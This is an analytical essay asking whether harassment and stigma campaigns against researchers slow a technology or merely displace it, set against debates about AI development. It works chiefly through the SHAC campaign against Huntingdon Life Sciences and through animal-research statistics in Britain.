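# Whether harassment and stigma campaigns against researchers slow a technology or displace it

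## What the question asks and how it can be answered

People who fear or condemn a technology sometimes try to stop it by targeting those who work on it. Activists have threatened abortion clinic staff and scientists who experiment on animals, and they have torn up trial plots of genetically modified crops. Health researchers have found their names on a public list of disputed grants. In 2025 and 2026, companies that build artificial intelligence also faced threats and attacks. The effect on the people is often clear, but the effect on the work is harder to establish, because a researcher may quit while a colleague takes over the project, a company may close a site and send its contracts abroad, or everyone may carry on with more security.

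A harassment campaign consists of repeated threats, intimidation or property damage aimed at people because of their work. A stigma campaign is an organised effort, which may be entirely lawful, to make a kind of work or an employer disreputable. English law gives a rough idea of where harassment begins. Under the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997*, harassing someone includes alarming them or causing them distress, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions, and speech counts as conduct. A subsection added later covers conduct that harasses two or more people, which matters when a campaign targets a whole staff. An American case helps show what remains lawful. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982), which concerned a boycott that had involved some threats, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the nonviolent part of such a campaign, and that its organisers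 owe no damages for the consequences of that part.

Criticism of an institution differs from both harassment and stigma. A lawsuit over a company's safety plan, or a petition against a university's new laboratory, seeks to change a decision, and it can succeed without making any employee afraid or ashamed. Real campaigns mix all three. Secondary targeting means putting pressure on a target's suppliers, banks, insurers or customers instead of the target itself. It may be a polite letter to a bank or a threat to the bank's staff. Grens's *Shift in Animal Research-Related Attacks* describes a report by a federation of American biology societies, which found that extremists had turned from universities towards individuals, business partners and investors. The best-known example of secondary targeting is the campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a contract research organisation (a company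 paid to run tests or studies for other companies).

### The dispute

The argument that pressure works is that people who can choose between several kinds of interesting, well-paid work have a reason to avoid the kind that gets them harassed or stigmatised. A campaign doesn't need to move everybody to have an effect. Geoffrey Miller's essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) makes the fullest version of this argument for lawful stigma. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks.) Miller expects stigma to deprive AI development of talent, investment and suppliers. He argues that AI researchers are used to high status, so they have few defences against losing it, and that they could move to gaming or cybersecurity without much sacrifice. He also thinks stigma prepares the way for legal bans, and cites those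 on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning after the 1990s. He rejects violence as almost always counterproductive.

A cruder version of the argument relies on fear instead of shame. *Taking political violence seriously* reports a friend's reasoning that violence would leave AI researchers "too scared to continue", then argues that nobody could make it work. Hardly anyone in the AI debate defends the fear argument in writing. According to *You can't trust violence*, the calls for violence have come from people online, while those who worry about extinction have solidly opposed it. That is one side's account, though it fits the essays here. The people under attack give some support to the idea that fear hampers research. In Hagan's *UK probes costs of extremism*, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, worried that security bills would eat into research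 budgets and that fear would deter recruits to animal research. This was a worry rather than a measured effect, but the Society had no obvious wish to make the campaigners look effective.

Opponents of this view think the work will go elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on further advances in AI capability, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that impeding one executive, researcher or company "does not change where AI is heading". He says a company would replace a chief who tried to shut its research down, and if a government ruined one firm, rivals would buy the chips it had meant to buy. *Risk of AI deceleration* applies the same reasoning to government restrictions and argues that they would change only where progress occurs and who controls it. It does allow that driving research into small private set-ups "may slow things down". Yudkowsky concludes instead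 that a ban has to hold everywhere, because work can move.

*Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy* also predicts that, where the work isn't displaced, frightened laboratories would cancel outside audits and classify their research, and cautious people would leave the field to colleagues more willing to take risks. The essay lists well over a dozen ways violence could backfire but gives no historical example of any of them. Miller's forecast comes with examples, but in most of them laws followed the stigma, so they can't show what stigma does alone. Settling the disagreement requires evidence from places where people have already tried such campaigns.

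### What can happen to the work

Displacement means that work stops in one place or with one person and continues elsewhere or with someone else. It is one of several possible outcomes, and each leaves different evidence.

| Outcome | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | The work ends and nobody takes it up | Papers, licences or contracts on that exact subject fall at the target and rise nowhere else for years |
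| Delayed | The same work resumes later | A gap in dated records, then a return to the earlier path |
| Moved to other people | A colleague or a rival firm continues it | Author lists, grant transfers, competitors' order books |
| Moved abroad | It continues in another country | Foreign licences and publications, new sites, staff who relocate |
| Made secret | It continues out of public view | Publications fall while staffing, spending and purchases of materials hold up |
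| Hardened | It continues in place, with protection | Security budgets, court injunctions, new laws, restricted access |

Hardening covers added guards, barriers, secrecy or legal protection after a threat, so it often overlaps with concealment. A chilling effect is a less visible loss, in which researchers avoid or disguise a subject because they expect trouble, though nothing forbids it. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), a study of researchers who had faced online harassment, gives examples. One participant stepped back from future projects with a team after receiving abuse over a paper that became one of the participant's most cited. Others studied a contentious subject indirectly, for instance by examining an ideology instead of the group that holds it, a change that a count of projects would not show.

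Surveys can detect some of these changes. Faunalytics' *Animal Research* summarises a poll of about 1,000 biomedical scientists by the journal *Nature*. Nearly a quarter said that animal rights activism had harmed them or someone they knew, and 15 per cent of those it had harmed said they had changed their research. That is at most about 4 per cent of the sample. But a poll of working scientists leaves out anyone who has quit the profession, and it can't show whether another laboratory took over research that a respondent dropped.

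Records of the materials scientists use come closer to answering the question. *Fire & mice* (Baruffaldi and colleagues, 2020) studies an interruption at JAX, a large supplier of laboratory mice. Publications that used the affected strains fell, and use of those strains did not recover after the supplier returned to full capacity. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that output dropped sharply among scientists who couldn't get their mice, especially those with no substitute, and that affected scientists turned to topics that were new to them. No campaign was involved, but the episode is a useful comparison because it shows that a temporary interruption can have a lasting effect on one line of work while the scientists go on working.

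### Why surrender and growth both mislead

Campaigners succeed against their target when a laboratory closes or a professor gives up, but that doesn't show that the technology slowed. The customer who wanted a test may still want it, and another laboratory may have room to do it. In *I'm a Professor*, two participants moved to other institutions because they could not get the support they needed. To someone watching only the universities they left, their research would have seemed to end.

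A campaign can reduce research even when the national total rises. Suppose a country's laboratories would have gone from 1,000 projects to 1,200 without a campaign, but reached only 1,150 with one. The campaign prevented 50 projects. Measuring its effect therefore requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, which nobody observes directly.

Criminologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because critics of local policing often say that it just moves crime elsewhere. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, recommends measuring three areas before and after an intervention: the area that received it, a nearby area where crime might go, and a similar control area that neither the intervention nor any displaced crime could reach. If the nearby area is too large, the displaced crimes are hard to detect among those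 already there. A national research total has the same problem, because it can hide both the loss at one laboratory and the gain at another.

In that literature, crime does not always move when police target it. Guerette reports a review of 102 studies that made 572 separate checks for displacement. It found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and the reverse in 27 per cent, with crime also falling in places or ways the police had not targeted. When crime did move, the amount displaced was usually smaller than the reduction at the original site.

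Research probably doesn't behave like crime, however. Guerette expects displacement where motivation is high, alternatives are familiar and opportunities are nearby. Unlike a casual shoplifter, who meets none of these conditions, a specialist with paying customers and several well-equipped competitors may meet all three, so the crime figures probably understate how often research would move. They do show that each claim of relocation needs its own evidence.

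### The offset and the break-even point

The offset is the share of the work lost at the target that reappears elsewhere, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It is similar to the "weighted displacement quotient" that *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* introduced for crime.

Suppose a laboratory stops 20 projects after a campaign, and other laboratories later take up 14 of them. The offset is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7, and the net fall is 6 projects. In general, if the target loses *L* projects and the offset is *d*, the net fall is *L*(1 − *d*).

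The answer can depend on when displacement is measured. Guerette warns that displaced crime may emerge only gradually, and most evaluations stop within two years. The offset for a laboratory's lost projects might be 0.2 after one year and 0.7 after five, in which case the campaign's main effect was to delay the work.

Fewer projects need not mean less danger, because the moved work may be riskier in its new home. Give every project one unit of danger at the start, for a total of 100. Let each moved project become *r* times as dangerous as before. The total is now 80 + 14*r*. It is below 100 only if 14*r* is less than 20, so *r* must be below 20 ÷ 14, or about 1.43. The general rule is that total danger falls only if

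*r* < 1 ÷ *d*.

Whether the total danger rises or falls does not depend on the number of projects. At an offset of 0.3, the total would fall even if the moved projects became three times as dangerous, while at an offset of 1, any increase in danger per project raises it. In the example, the campaign closes 20 projects and ends 6 of them for good, but the total still rises to 108 if the moved projects become twice as dangerous.

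*r* can be above or below 1, because work may become more dangerous if it moves to a lightly regulated country and less dangerous if it moves to a more careful laboratory. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, found that laboratories kept up their output after a safety shock, while those that had used the most dangerous substances cut their use of hazardous materials. So danger per project can fall without a fall in research, although these laboratories faced pressure over safety, not a campaign to end their work.

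The formula also treats the remaining 80 projects as unchanged, but hardening could make them more dangerous too if secrecy drives out inspectors and critics. Even with *r* equal to 1, a 7.5 per cent rise in the danger of each of these projects would cancel the whole gain.

A deeper objection is that adding up projects suits only harms that grow with the amount of work, such as the number of animals used in experiments. Yudkowsky argues that superhuman AI is different, because one success anywhere would endanger everyone. On his view, shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would delay the danger slightly rather than spare 5 per cent of the victims, and it would add less than 5 per cent to the time remaining, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. If he is right, the relevant measure for AI is how long the first success is delayed, and a project count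 is a poor guide to that.

### The effect on lawful critics

A campaign can also help or hurt people who oppose the same work by legal means. The radical flank effect occurs when a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. In AI, the moderate wing engages in lawful safety advocacy, which means legal efforts to make AI development safer or slower, such as research, lobbying, litigation, open letters and peaceful protest. Much of it is directed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Yudkowsky cites statistics that nonviolent movements reach their goals more often than violent ones. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that such studies may suffer from publication bias, since few scholars want to write or approve a paper finding that violent protest works. The objection is fair, but it offers no evidence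 that violence works.

### Five questions for each case

None of the cases has a clean control group, and several have no usable count of projects. We can still compare the cases by asking five questions about each.

1. Can the target be replaced? A firm that sells a standard test has competitors. A scientist with a rare skill and a colony of trained animals may have no successor.

2. Can the work move? Equipment, licences, patients and data may tie it to one place. If they don't, a hostile city or country loses the work and the rest of the world keeps it.

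3. Does demand persist? A regulator that requires a safety test creates a customer for whoever is willing to run it. Curiosity-driven research may depend on one person's interest and one grant.

4. Does the state step in? Police, courts and ministers can protect a target and keep it open. Officials can also give way to the campaign, or turn its complaint into a law that binds everyone.

5. Does the work become harder to see? Guerette notes that displacement is sometimes undetectable, as when offenders move to a jurisdiction that yields no data. Research that goes private or abroad poses the same difficulty, and a fall in the public record may then measure concealment instead of decline.

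## Huntingdon Life Sciences and the campaign to close it

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals at two sites in eastern England and one in New Jersey. Activists spent fifteen years trying to close it. The figures are unusually good because the company published accounts through the worst of the campaign, so we can check each side's claims against orders, revenue and staff numbers.

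According to Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of Huntingdon's new American parent, governments required essentially all of its testing for drug makers. Customers therefore couldn't just give up the tests, but they could take them elsewhere. Covance, Quintiles and Charles River offered a similar range of services, and the large drug companies had their own laboratories.

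### The films of 1997

In March 1997 Channel 4, a British television channel, showed undercover film of Huntingdon workers hitting and shouting at beagles. The company dismissed the workers. Animal Aid's *Huntingdon's 11th hour reprieve*, a campaigners' account, says the film also contained evidence of faulty research data. Drug companies had reason to care about this, because a regulator can reject a study if it doubts the records. Huntingdon's New Jersey laboratory also faced allegations. In July the British government made a statement to Parliament about its own investigation.

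Customers cancelled existing orders and placed fewer new ones. Revenue fell from $104.3 million in 1997 to $87.2 million in 1998, and the operating loss grew from $4.9 million to $34.6 million. Because many studies run for months or years, clients were also reluctant to place new work until Huntingdon's finances were stable, Life Sciences Research reported.

In September 1998, before the campaign to close Huntingdon began, investors led by Andrew Baker, a former laboratory executive, put new money into the company, and Brian Cass arrived from Covance to run it. Huntingdon's banks agreed to keep lending it £24.5 million until August 2000, and it borrowed the full amount.

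### The campaign and the flight of the banks

Three British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in November 1999, soon after taking part in a campaign that closed a farm breeding cats for laboratories. They said they aimed to close Huntingdon within three years. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) gives the most detailed account of the SHAC campaign. It draws on interviews with twenty of the organisers, most of whom had been to prison, and with two police representatives and a company director. One or both of the researchers also attended seven weeks of trials.

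One account divides the campaign into rapid growth (1999 to 2001), a peak (2002 to 2007) and a decline (2008 to 2014). An open wing chose the targets and organised protests, many of them lawful, including about 850 demonstrations outside the company's two English sites between 2000 and 2002. A clandestine wing made threats and damaged property. Violence against people was rare, though in 2001 attackers injured the managing director, Brian Cass, and the marketing director, Andrew Gay, at their homes.

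Huntingdon's financiers were the first to leave. *Financial houses scared off by vivisectionist threats* (Kenyon, 2001) listed HSBC, Merrill Lynch, Credit Suisse First Boston, Barclays and several brokers among those that had backed away. Huntingdon's share price had fallen 76 per cent in a year, leaving the company worth £7 million. The New York Stock Exchange suspended Huntingdon's shares in December 2000 because the company's market value was below $50 million.

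In March 2001 Huntingdon lost both of its London market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices for a share. The company said its London listing ended on 24 January 2002, while it was moving to the United States, though some accounts treat the loss of the market makers as the end of the listing. An American quotation system also dropped the shares in October 2001, because nobody had posted a price for five trading days in a row.

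### Two rescues in 2001

By January 2001 Huntingdon owed £22.6 million on its bank loan and had run out of extensions. Protests had forced it to postpone talks with American investors, and it would go into receivership unless its lenders gave it more time (*Huntingdon faces receivership as protesters target financial backers*, Manufacturing Chemist, 2001). The debt came largely from the slump after the films, but the campaign had made it very hard to refinance.

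The first rescue came just as the loan fell due. The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon rescued by US backer* described the lender as an anonymous American financial group. The lender was Stephens, an Arkansas investment firm and Huntingdon's largest shareholder, which took over bank debt and agreed to postpone repayment until June 2006.

Six months later, no commercial bank in Britain would run Huntingdon's accounts, so the company would soon have had no ordinary way to pay its staff or deposit its customers' payments. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* reported that the Bank would handle more than £100 million a year of the company's receipts and payments.

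The government's help was more limited than "bail out" suggests. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said in a parliamentary answer that her department would provide no overdraft or other financial support and would recover its direct costs (Hansard, 2001). Another minister told Parliament that Huntingdon was using the department's accounts at the Bank of England and was not itself a customer of the Bank. Hansard also records that ministers had already agreed, at the time of the January refinancing, to provide basic banking if necessary.

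Insurance was the next service Huntingdon lost. The broker Marsh withdrew after activists demonstrated outside its offices, and in 2002 the British government arranged worldwide cover. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* called this the first time the government had insured a commercial company, apart from terrorism cover. According to Hansard (2003), Huntingdon repaid the full cost of arranging both services, though the government accepted that it might have to pay out on the insurance.

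### The move to the United States

The company also moved under a US parent. Life Sciences Research, a Maryland company set up in July 2001 for this purpose, offered its own shares in exchange for Huntingdon's and completed the takeover in March 2002. The directors considered the United States "a more hospitable corporate environment", with privacy rules that would benefit shareholders.

The campaign displaced Huntingdon's ownership, but its work stayed at the same laboratories. The company's British workforce grew from 1,093 at the end of 2000 to 1,161 a year later, during the worst year of the crisis, and reached 1,303 by the end of 2008. The English sites earned about 76 per cent of the company's revenue in 2001, and its sites outside the United States earned about 77 per cent in 2008.

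### Why suppliers gave way

Secondary targeting depends on a company's business partners having less at stake than the company itself. Suppose a broker earns £20,000 a year from dealing in a company's shares and expects protests to cost it £50,000 in guards, lost time and frightened staff. It will drop the client even if it thinks the protesters are wrong. The company would pay the £50,000 because its survival is at stake.

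In 2001 Huntingdon spent $400,000 on legal and other costs connected with the campaign and another $500,000 on extra security in New Jersey, together less than 1 per cent of its revenue. Paying for guards and lawyers could never have bankrupted the company, but it also could not make a bank keep the company's account open.

Each departure made the next more likely. When a bank left, campaigners saw that pressure worked, and fewer firms remained to share it. One activist told Ellefsen and Busher about a protest by some ten people at a London company, where a demonstrator kicked over a table at a champagne reception. He remembered reading frightened witnesses' accounts in the *Financial Times* the next day, and the company then dropped Huntingdon. This is an activist's recollection of a victory, but it suggests that a small group could seem powerful because firms were reacting to what they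 thought might happen next.

For *The animal rights movement* (2014), Green interviewed 20 people from universities, contract laboratories, equipment makers and security consultancies. He concluded that contract laboratories and equipment makers took most of the attacks, and that businesses did not treat the movement as a normal risk when they chose their partners. Green openly sympathizes with the industry, but his finding about how businesses chose partners reflects poorly on it.

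The Association of Medical Research Charities, whose 112 members spent £540 million a year on research, withdrew its money from HSBC in protest after the bank gave in to the campaign. Kenyon reported that the association might advise its members to do the same. The protest came too late to affect HSBC's decision, but if enough customers act this way, a bank may lose more by abandoning a target than by standing by it.

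Ellefsen and Busher, citing earlier studies, report that over 250 companies cut their links with Huntingdon. A large customer may count no more than a minor supplier in this figure, so it can't be converted into an amount of lost work. The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon* reports that the campaign's leaders targeted more than 40 companies, a much lower number. The two counts must use different definitions.

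### Why the company survived

To close Huntingdon this way, the campaign had to drive off every possible provider of at least one essential service. The replacements Huntingdon found had more at stake than the providers that had left, or were harder for the campaign to reach.

Stephens stood to lose its investment if the company failed. Baker, the chairman, lent his own money and later converted most of the loan into shares. Even Stephens sold all its interests in February 2002, but it passed its loans to a third party that the company did not name. The main loan still wasn't due until 2006, so Stephens's exit took no money out of the company. In 2005 a company that Baker controlled bought the three laboratory sites for $40 million and leased them back, and Huntingdon used the proceeds to help pay off the old debt.

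Huntingdon and ministers both claimed that the company's collapse could threaten the British pharmaceutical industry, so the government had reasons to help that went beyond one firm's finances. Activists could embarrass a ministry, but they could not easily persuade it to abandon Huntingdon. Times Higher Education quotes Hewitt telling Parliament that the aim was to protect the company from "criminal intimidation and assault".

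Huntingdon's customers still needed their tests. The company kept their names secret, which made them harder to target, and drug makers had a common interest in showing that intimidation would fail. Soon after the January refinancing, The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon Life losses deepen* quoted Cass, the managing director, as saying that client support "has been tangible". He had reason to say so, but orders grew by 9 per cent in 2001, and orders from drug companies at the English sites grew by 41 per cent.

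Huntingdon's survival was probably expensive. Arranging new loans cost $1.8 million in 2000 and the American takeover cost another $1.7 million in 2001, together several times as much as the guards and lawyers. In 2008 the company's net interest bill was $11.3 million, nearly a third of its operating income. Nobody knows how much interest a competitor with the same debts would have paid if it had not been targeted by a campaign.

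### The prosecutions and the end

Campaign activity in the United States grew after Huntingdon moved there. In May 2004 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged seven activists with offences that included animal enterprise terrorism and interstate stalking. They later dropped the case against one, and in March 2006 a jury convicted the other six and the organisation SHAC-USA on all counts. The case was largely about the group's website, which prosecutors said the defendants had used to incite attacks on people who did business with Huntingdon.

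The six defendants relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected political speech unless it incites imminent lawless action. Their convictions show where a boycott can lose the protection the Court gave nonviolent organisers in *Claiborne Hardware*. They received sentences of between a year and a day and six years, and the judge ordered them to pay the company $1 million. In November 2006 Congress widened the law on animal enterprise terrorism to cover pressure on a target's business partners.

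In Britain, police arrested SHAC's three founders in May 2007, and in 2009 a court jailed them for between nine and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. The campaign continued with fewer people until 2014, when SHAC announced its end and blamed an "onslaught of government repression". Ellefsen and Busher accept that repression did much to end the campaign, but add that its failure led activists to reconsider their methods and seek public support.

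Repression may explain why SHAC ended, but it can't explain why Huntingdon survived 2001. It also doesn't explain the first years of the company's recovery, because Huntingdon was profitable before any of these convictions.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Operating result ($m) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 104.3 | −4.9 | Undercover films |
| 1998 | 87.2 | −34.6 | New investors and managers |
| 1999 | 94.2 | −2.5 | SHAC begins in November |
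| 2000 | 96.0 | −1.7 | Banks and brokers start to leave |
| 2001 | 99.2 | −3.5 | Both rescues |
| 2004 | 157.6 | 15.8 | American organisers charged |
| 2005 | 172.0 | 21.0 | Sale and leaseback of the laboratories |
| 2006 | 192.2 | 9.6 | American organisers convicted |
| 2007 | 236.8 | 31.9 | British arrests |
| 2008 | 242.4 | 35.9 | Campaign in decline |

The later figures come from Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* for 2008. They slightly overstate the recovery, because the company earned most of its money in pounds and reported it in dollars, and the pound had risen. The same £22.6 million debt was worth $32.9 million in January 2001 and $41.1 million in 2005.

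### Near-collapse and "very little" impact

In March 2015 Andrew Gay, the marketing director whom activists had attacked in 2001, said that the campaign had had "very little" impact on Huntingdon's business or staff over the previous eight years (BioPharma-Reporter, *Animal rights protests have had little impact on preclinical services sector*). His remark is compatible with Ellefsen and Busher's account of a company on the brink of collapse, because they were describing 2001.

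The accounts support him for the start of his period. Life Sciences Research reported 2008 revenue of $242.4 million, operating income of $35.9 million and net income of $10.4 million in *LSR Announces Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2008 Results* (2009). Orders weakened late that year, which the company blamed on the economic downturn and restructuring at drug companies.

New orders then fell 36 per cent, from $70.2 million in the second quarter of 2008 to $44.7 million in the same quarter of 2009. This was far worse than any annual change in revenue while SHAC was at its strongest. Outsourcing-Pharma's *LSR's operating income falls* (2009) quotes the company blaming "short-term softness in demand". In 2012 Huntingdon made only a marginal profit on turnover of £73 million, according to The Independent, although the campaign had been at a low level for years.

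Gay also made the bolder claim that even at the campaign's height in the early 2000s, the research business grew "in line with the market". This is roughly true over the long run. Revenue grew by about 13.6 per cent a year between 2001 and 2008, or rather less without the stronger pound, and the company estimated in 2002 that its market was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

The claim doesn't fit the last quarter of 2000 and early 2001. The Pharma Letter reported Baker saying at the time that the campaign had hurt orders and delayed the start of studies. The claim also leaves out the company's shares. As late as 2008, Life Sciences Research warned investors that harassment of brokers and others in the financial world had made its stock harder to trade and pushed down the price.

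Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. Huntingdon needed customers and lenders to believe it was safe to deal with, and SHAC's organisers wanted their campaign to have had an effect. The accounts suggest that the campaign severely damaged the company's finances for about two years but hurt its sales much less.

### Exposure or fear

Huntingdon's largest fall in revenue came a year before SHAC existed, which suggests that the undercover films, rather than intimidation, caused much of the damage. Mark Matfield of the Research Defence Society said that Huntingdon lost a great deal of business after the undercover investigations, mainly from drug companies. He described a feeling among scientists and business people that the company "had transgressed in a very serious way". His society lobbied for animal research, so he had no reason to exaggerate the investigators' effect.

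A rough calculation suggests that Huntingdon fell much further behind the market in 1998 than in the campaign years of 2000 and 2001. Suppose the market was already growing by 10 per cent a year in 1997. Huntingdon shrank by 16 per cent in 1998, which left it 24 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace. In 2000 and 2001 its revenue grew by nearly 8 and nearly 9 per cent, after adjustment for exchange rates, so it fell about another 3 per cent behind over those two years. If the market was growing by 15 per cent a year, the shortfalls were 27 per cent in 1998 and 11 per cent over the two campaign years.

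On either assumption, Huntingdon lost more sales to the exposure than to fear. But the comparison probably understates the effect of fear. A company recovering from a scandal should grow faster than its market for a while as old customers return, and intimidation may have kept some of Huntingdon's away. The estimate of market growth is also the company's own and dates from 2002.

The fall in orders in late 2000 also had mixed causes. The company blamed both threats to its clients and doubts about its refinancing. Orders recovered once it had the new loan, even though the threats continued. This suggests that many customers worried less about activists than about paying for a study that the company might go bankrupt before finishing. If so, the campaign reduced orders mostly through its pressure on the company's banks.

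For the financiers, by contrast, intimidation mattered more than the films. The banks kept lending after the films and left when activists threatened their staff. But even here the two causes are hard to separate, because the films gave SHAC its reason to campaign, and the slump that followed them left the company making losses with a large debt about to fall due. The same intimidation might have done little to a profitable company without debts.

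### Where the tests went

The accounts don't show which rivals, if any, received the lost orders. Tracing them would require Covance's or Charles River's order books, or customers' records of where they sent each compound. Life Sciences Research did say that work could go to competing laboratories or to customers' own laboratories.

Rival contract laboratories and drug companies' own laboratories both had room for the work Huntingdon lost. Huntingdon's revenue fell by $17 million in 1998, which was little more than 1 per cent of the outsourced market as the company estimated it a few years later (about $1 billion a year for drugs and $300 million for other products). Drug companies also did about 70 per cent of their preclinical testing themselves. Since regulators still required the tests, the offset was probably close to 1, meaning that other laboratories did nearly all the lost work, apart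 from delays and any projects that customers dropped for other reasons. This is an inference from the size of the market and the regulators' requirement, and it would be wrong if rivals had been full or if the tests needed some skill that only Huntingdon had.

The campaign may have displaced some work within the company, as customers favoured its New Jersey site over its English ones. In 2000, when the campaign was concentrated in Britain, revenue grew by only 1.4 per cent at the English sites after adjustment for exchange rates, while it grew by 32 per cent in New Jersey. The pattern reversed in 2001. However, the New Jersey orders had already been growing quickly in 1999, and the company attributed the later slowdown there mainly to mergers among its chemical customers.

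Moving a test to a competitor did not put it beyond the campaigners' reach, because they also targeted Covance and Charles River. Both companies declined to comment when BioPharma-Reporter asked about the effect on their business, so its headline about the whole sector relies heavily on Gay. He also said that much research had gone on "behind closed doors" in those years. That secrecy is a form of hardening, and it is hard to reconcile with the openness policy the company described to its investors.

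Baker made an offer for the company in 2009 and took it private. PharmaTimes' *CEO Baker puts in offer for Life Sciences Research* mentions reports that he wanted to move its headquarters back to Britain, where violent activism had waned. In 2014, the year SHAC ended its campaign, the company merged with Harlan Laboratories, an American supplier of research animals. The combined company was renamed Envigo in 2015. In 2019, Huntingdon's old rival Covance bought Envigo's contract testing business, including the laboratories that SHAC had tried to close.

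## Animal research in Britain as a whole

Huntingdon survived because it replaced the lenders, bank and insurer that had left. Smaller firms did worse, and campaigners closed three breeders of laboratory animals in less than ten years. Those were their clearest victories, but a breeder's closure reduces research only if its customers can't get animals elsewhere.

### The breeders that closed

Consort Kennels, which bred beagles for laboratories near Hereford, closed in September 1997 after ten months of daily protests and several raids. Some of the same activists then targeted Hillgrove, an Oxfordshire farm that bred cats, and it closed in 1999.

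Darley Oaks, a Staffordshire farm where the Hall family bred guinea pigs for medical research, held out longer. Monaghan and da Silva (2023), in *Militant Animal Rights Activity*, date the campaign against it from 1999 to 2006 and list arson, death threats, hoax bombs and a smear campaign. A law firm's briefing, *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (CMS Law-Now, 2005), reports 450 alleged incidents between February 2003 and December 2004. In October 2004 extremists stole the remains of a relative of the family from a graveyard. In 2005 the Halls announced that they would stop breeding guinea pigs.

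The police and ministers were slow to see how important these firms were to the drug industry. Mills (2012), a police officer, argues in the doctoral thesis *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* that until 2004 the government seemed content to treat the campaigns against Consort and Hillgrove as a form of protest. Ownership probably mattered too. Huntingdon could change its owners and keep its laboratories running, whereas a family under threat at home has a strong reason to give up the business.

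The available evidence suggests that most of the breeders' customers found other suppliers, but confirming this would require the breeders' sales records and the laboratories' later orders. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), laboratories carried out 2,889 procedures on dogs in 2025, mostly for tests that regulators require. A British company, MBR Acres, still breeds dogs for such tests. Laboratories use far fewer cats, and in 2025 they used only 19 that had not been used before. We can't attribute that low number to Hillgrove's closure without knowing how many cats laboratories used before it and the reasons for any decline.

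Laboratories also imported animals, and activists began "picking off" the transport companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* (2014). In 2012 the ferry operator Stena Line stopped carrying laboratory animals, which closed the last commercial sea route for bringing them into Britain. British Airways also refused them, so researchers had to rely on a few foreign airlines. With fewer British breeders, laboratories would have depended more on these routes.

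If imports replaced the animals that Consort, Hillgrove and Darley Oaks had bred, the closures may have increased suffering, because the imported animals would have endured longer journeys than animals sent by road from British farms.

### Cambridge withdraws and Oxford builds

The University of Cambridge dropped its plan for a primate research centre in January 2004, although it had the basic funding and the deputy prime minister had granted planning permission. In *Halt on Cambridge primate centre*, Nancy Rothwell, a physiologist who chaired a group representing British bioscience societies on animal research, gives three reasons for the decision. They are a significant rise in building costs, the continuing cost of security, and the effect of further protests on the university and its neighbours. She thought the decision was sad but probably inevitable, because a university has to stay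 open to thousands of students and so can't protect itself as a company can.

The protest group at Cambridge renamed itself SPEAK and moved on to Oxford, where the university was building a biomedical facility that would house primates. The contractor pulled out in 2004. Extremists planted bombs in college buildings and in 2005 burned down a college boathouse. A court later jailed one of SPEAK's founders for ten years for conspiracy to commit arson, though the group described itself as a purely legal campaign. Construction resumed in late 2005, after more than a year's delay, and the laboratory opened in 2008.

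Oxford's success suggests that Rothwell was too pessimistic about what a university could withstand, although Oxford had help that Cambridge had lacked. By the time its building work resumed, the government had passed a new law and the police had made animal rights extremism a priority. Oxford's researchers also gained public support in early 2006, when a 16-year-old staged a one-man demonstration in favour of animal research and students then organised a rally, against the advice of the university's security staff. Tom Holder, one of the organisers, estimated that the rally drew three times as many people as an anti-vivisection rally on the same day. The main legislation had come a year earlier, although Holder believes such rallies helped to persuade the government and police to act.

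Rising building costs might have ended Cambridge's project even without the protesters, so its loss can't be attributed to the campaign alone. The research could also continue without the building. Rothwell suggested housing primates near the smaller units in existing laboratories, though she expected this to cost significantly more in many cases. Some projects probably went ahead elsewhere, later or at greater expense, while others never began. Counting each kind would require the scientists' own plans and grant applications.

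### What the national counts can show

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, licenses animal experiments and publishes an annual count of procedures. A procedure is, roughly, any scientific use of an animal that may hurt it at least as much as inserting a needle would. The count is slightly higher than the number of animals used, because scientists use some animals more than once.

| Year | Procedures (millions) | Circumstances |
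|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Just over 2.5 | Consort and Hillgrove close |
| 2001 | Between 2.54 and 2.64 | Huntingdon's financial crisis |
| 2012 | About 4 | Extremist violence has almost ended |
| 2015 | Over 4 | Peak |
| 2023 | 2.67 | Decline under way |
| 2024 | 2.64 | Lowest since 2001 |
| 2025 | 2.54 | Lowest under the 1986 Act that governs these experiments |

Times Higher Education gives the figures for the late 1990s and 2012, and the Home Office (2025) those for 2023 and 2024. The notes beside the last two years list 2024 as the lowest count since 2001 and 2025 as the lowest of all, so the 2001 count must lie between them. Procedures fell from 1987 to 2001, rose to a peak in 2015, then mostly declined. Pandemic lockdowns partly explain the sharp drop in 2020. The Home Office warns that some of its figures from before 2014 are not comparable with later ones.

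The national count rose during the worst years of the campaigns and fell during a decade with little violence, the reverse of what we would expect if intimidation had driven it. The earlier decline is also weak evidence that the campaigns reduced the count. It began in the mid-1970s, from a peak of 5.5 million, around the time activists founded the Animal Liberation Front, the loose network behind many later attacks, so there was little time for the attacks to have started it.

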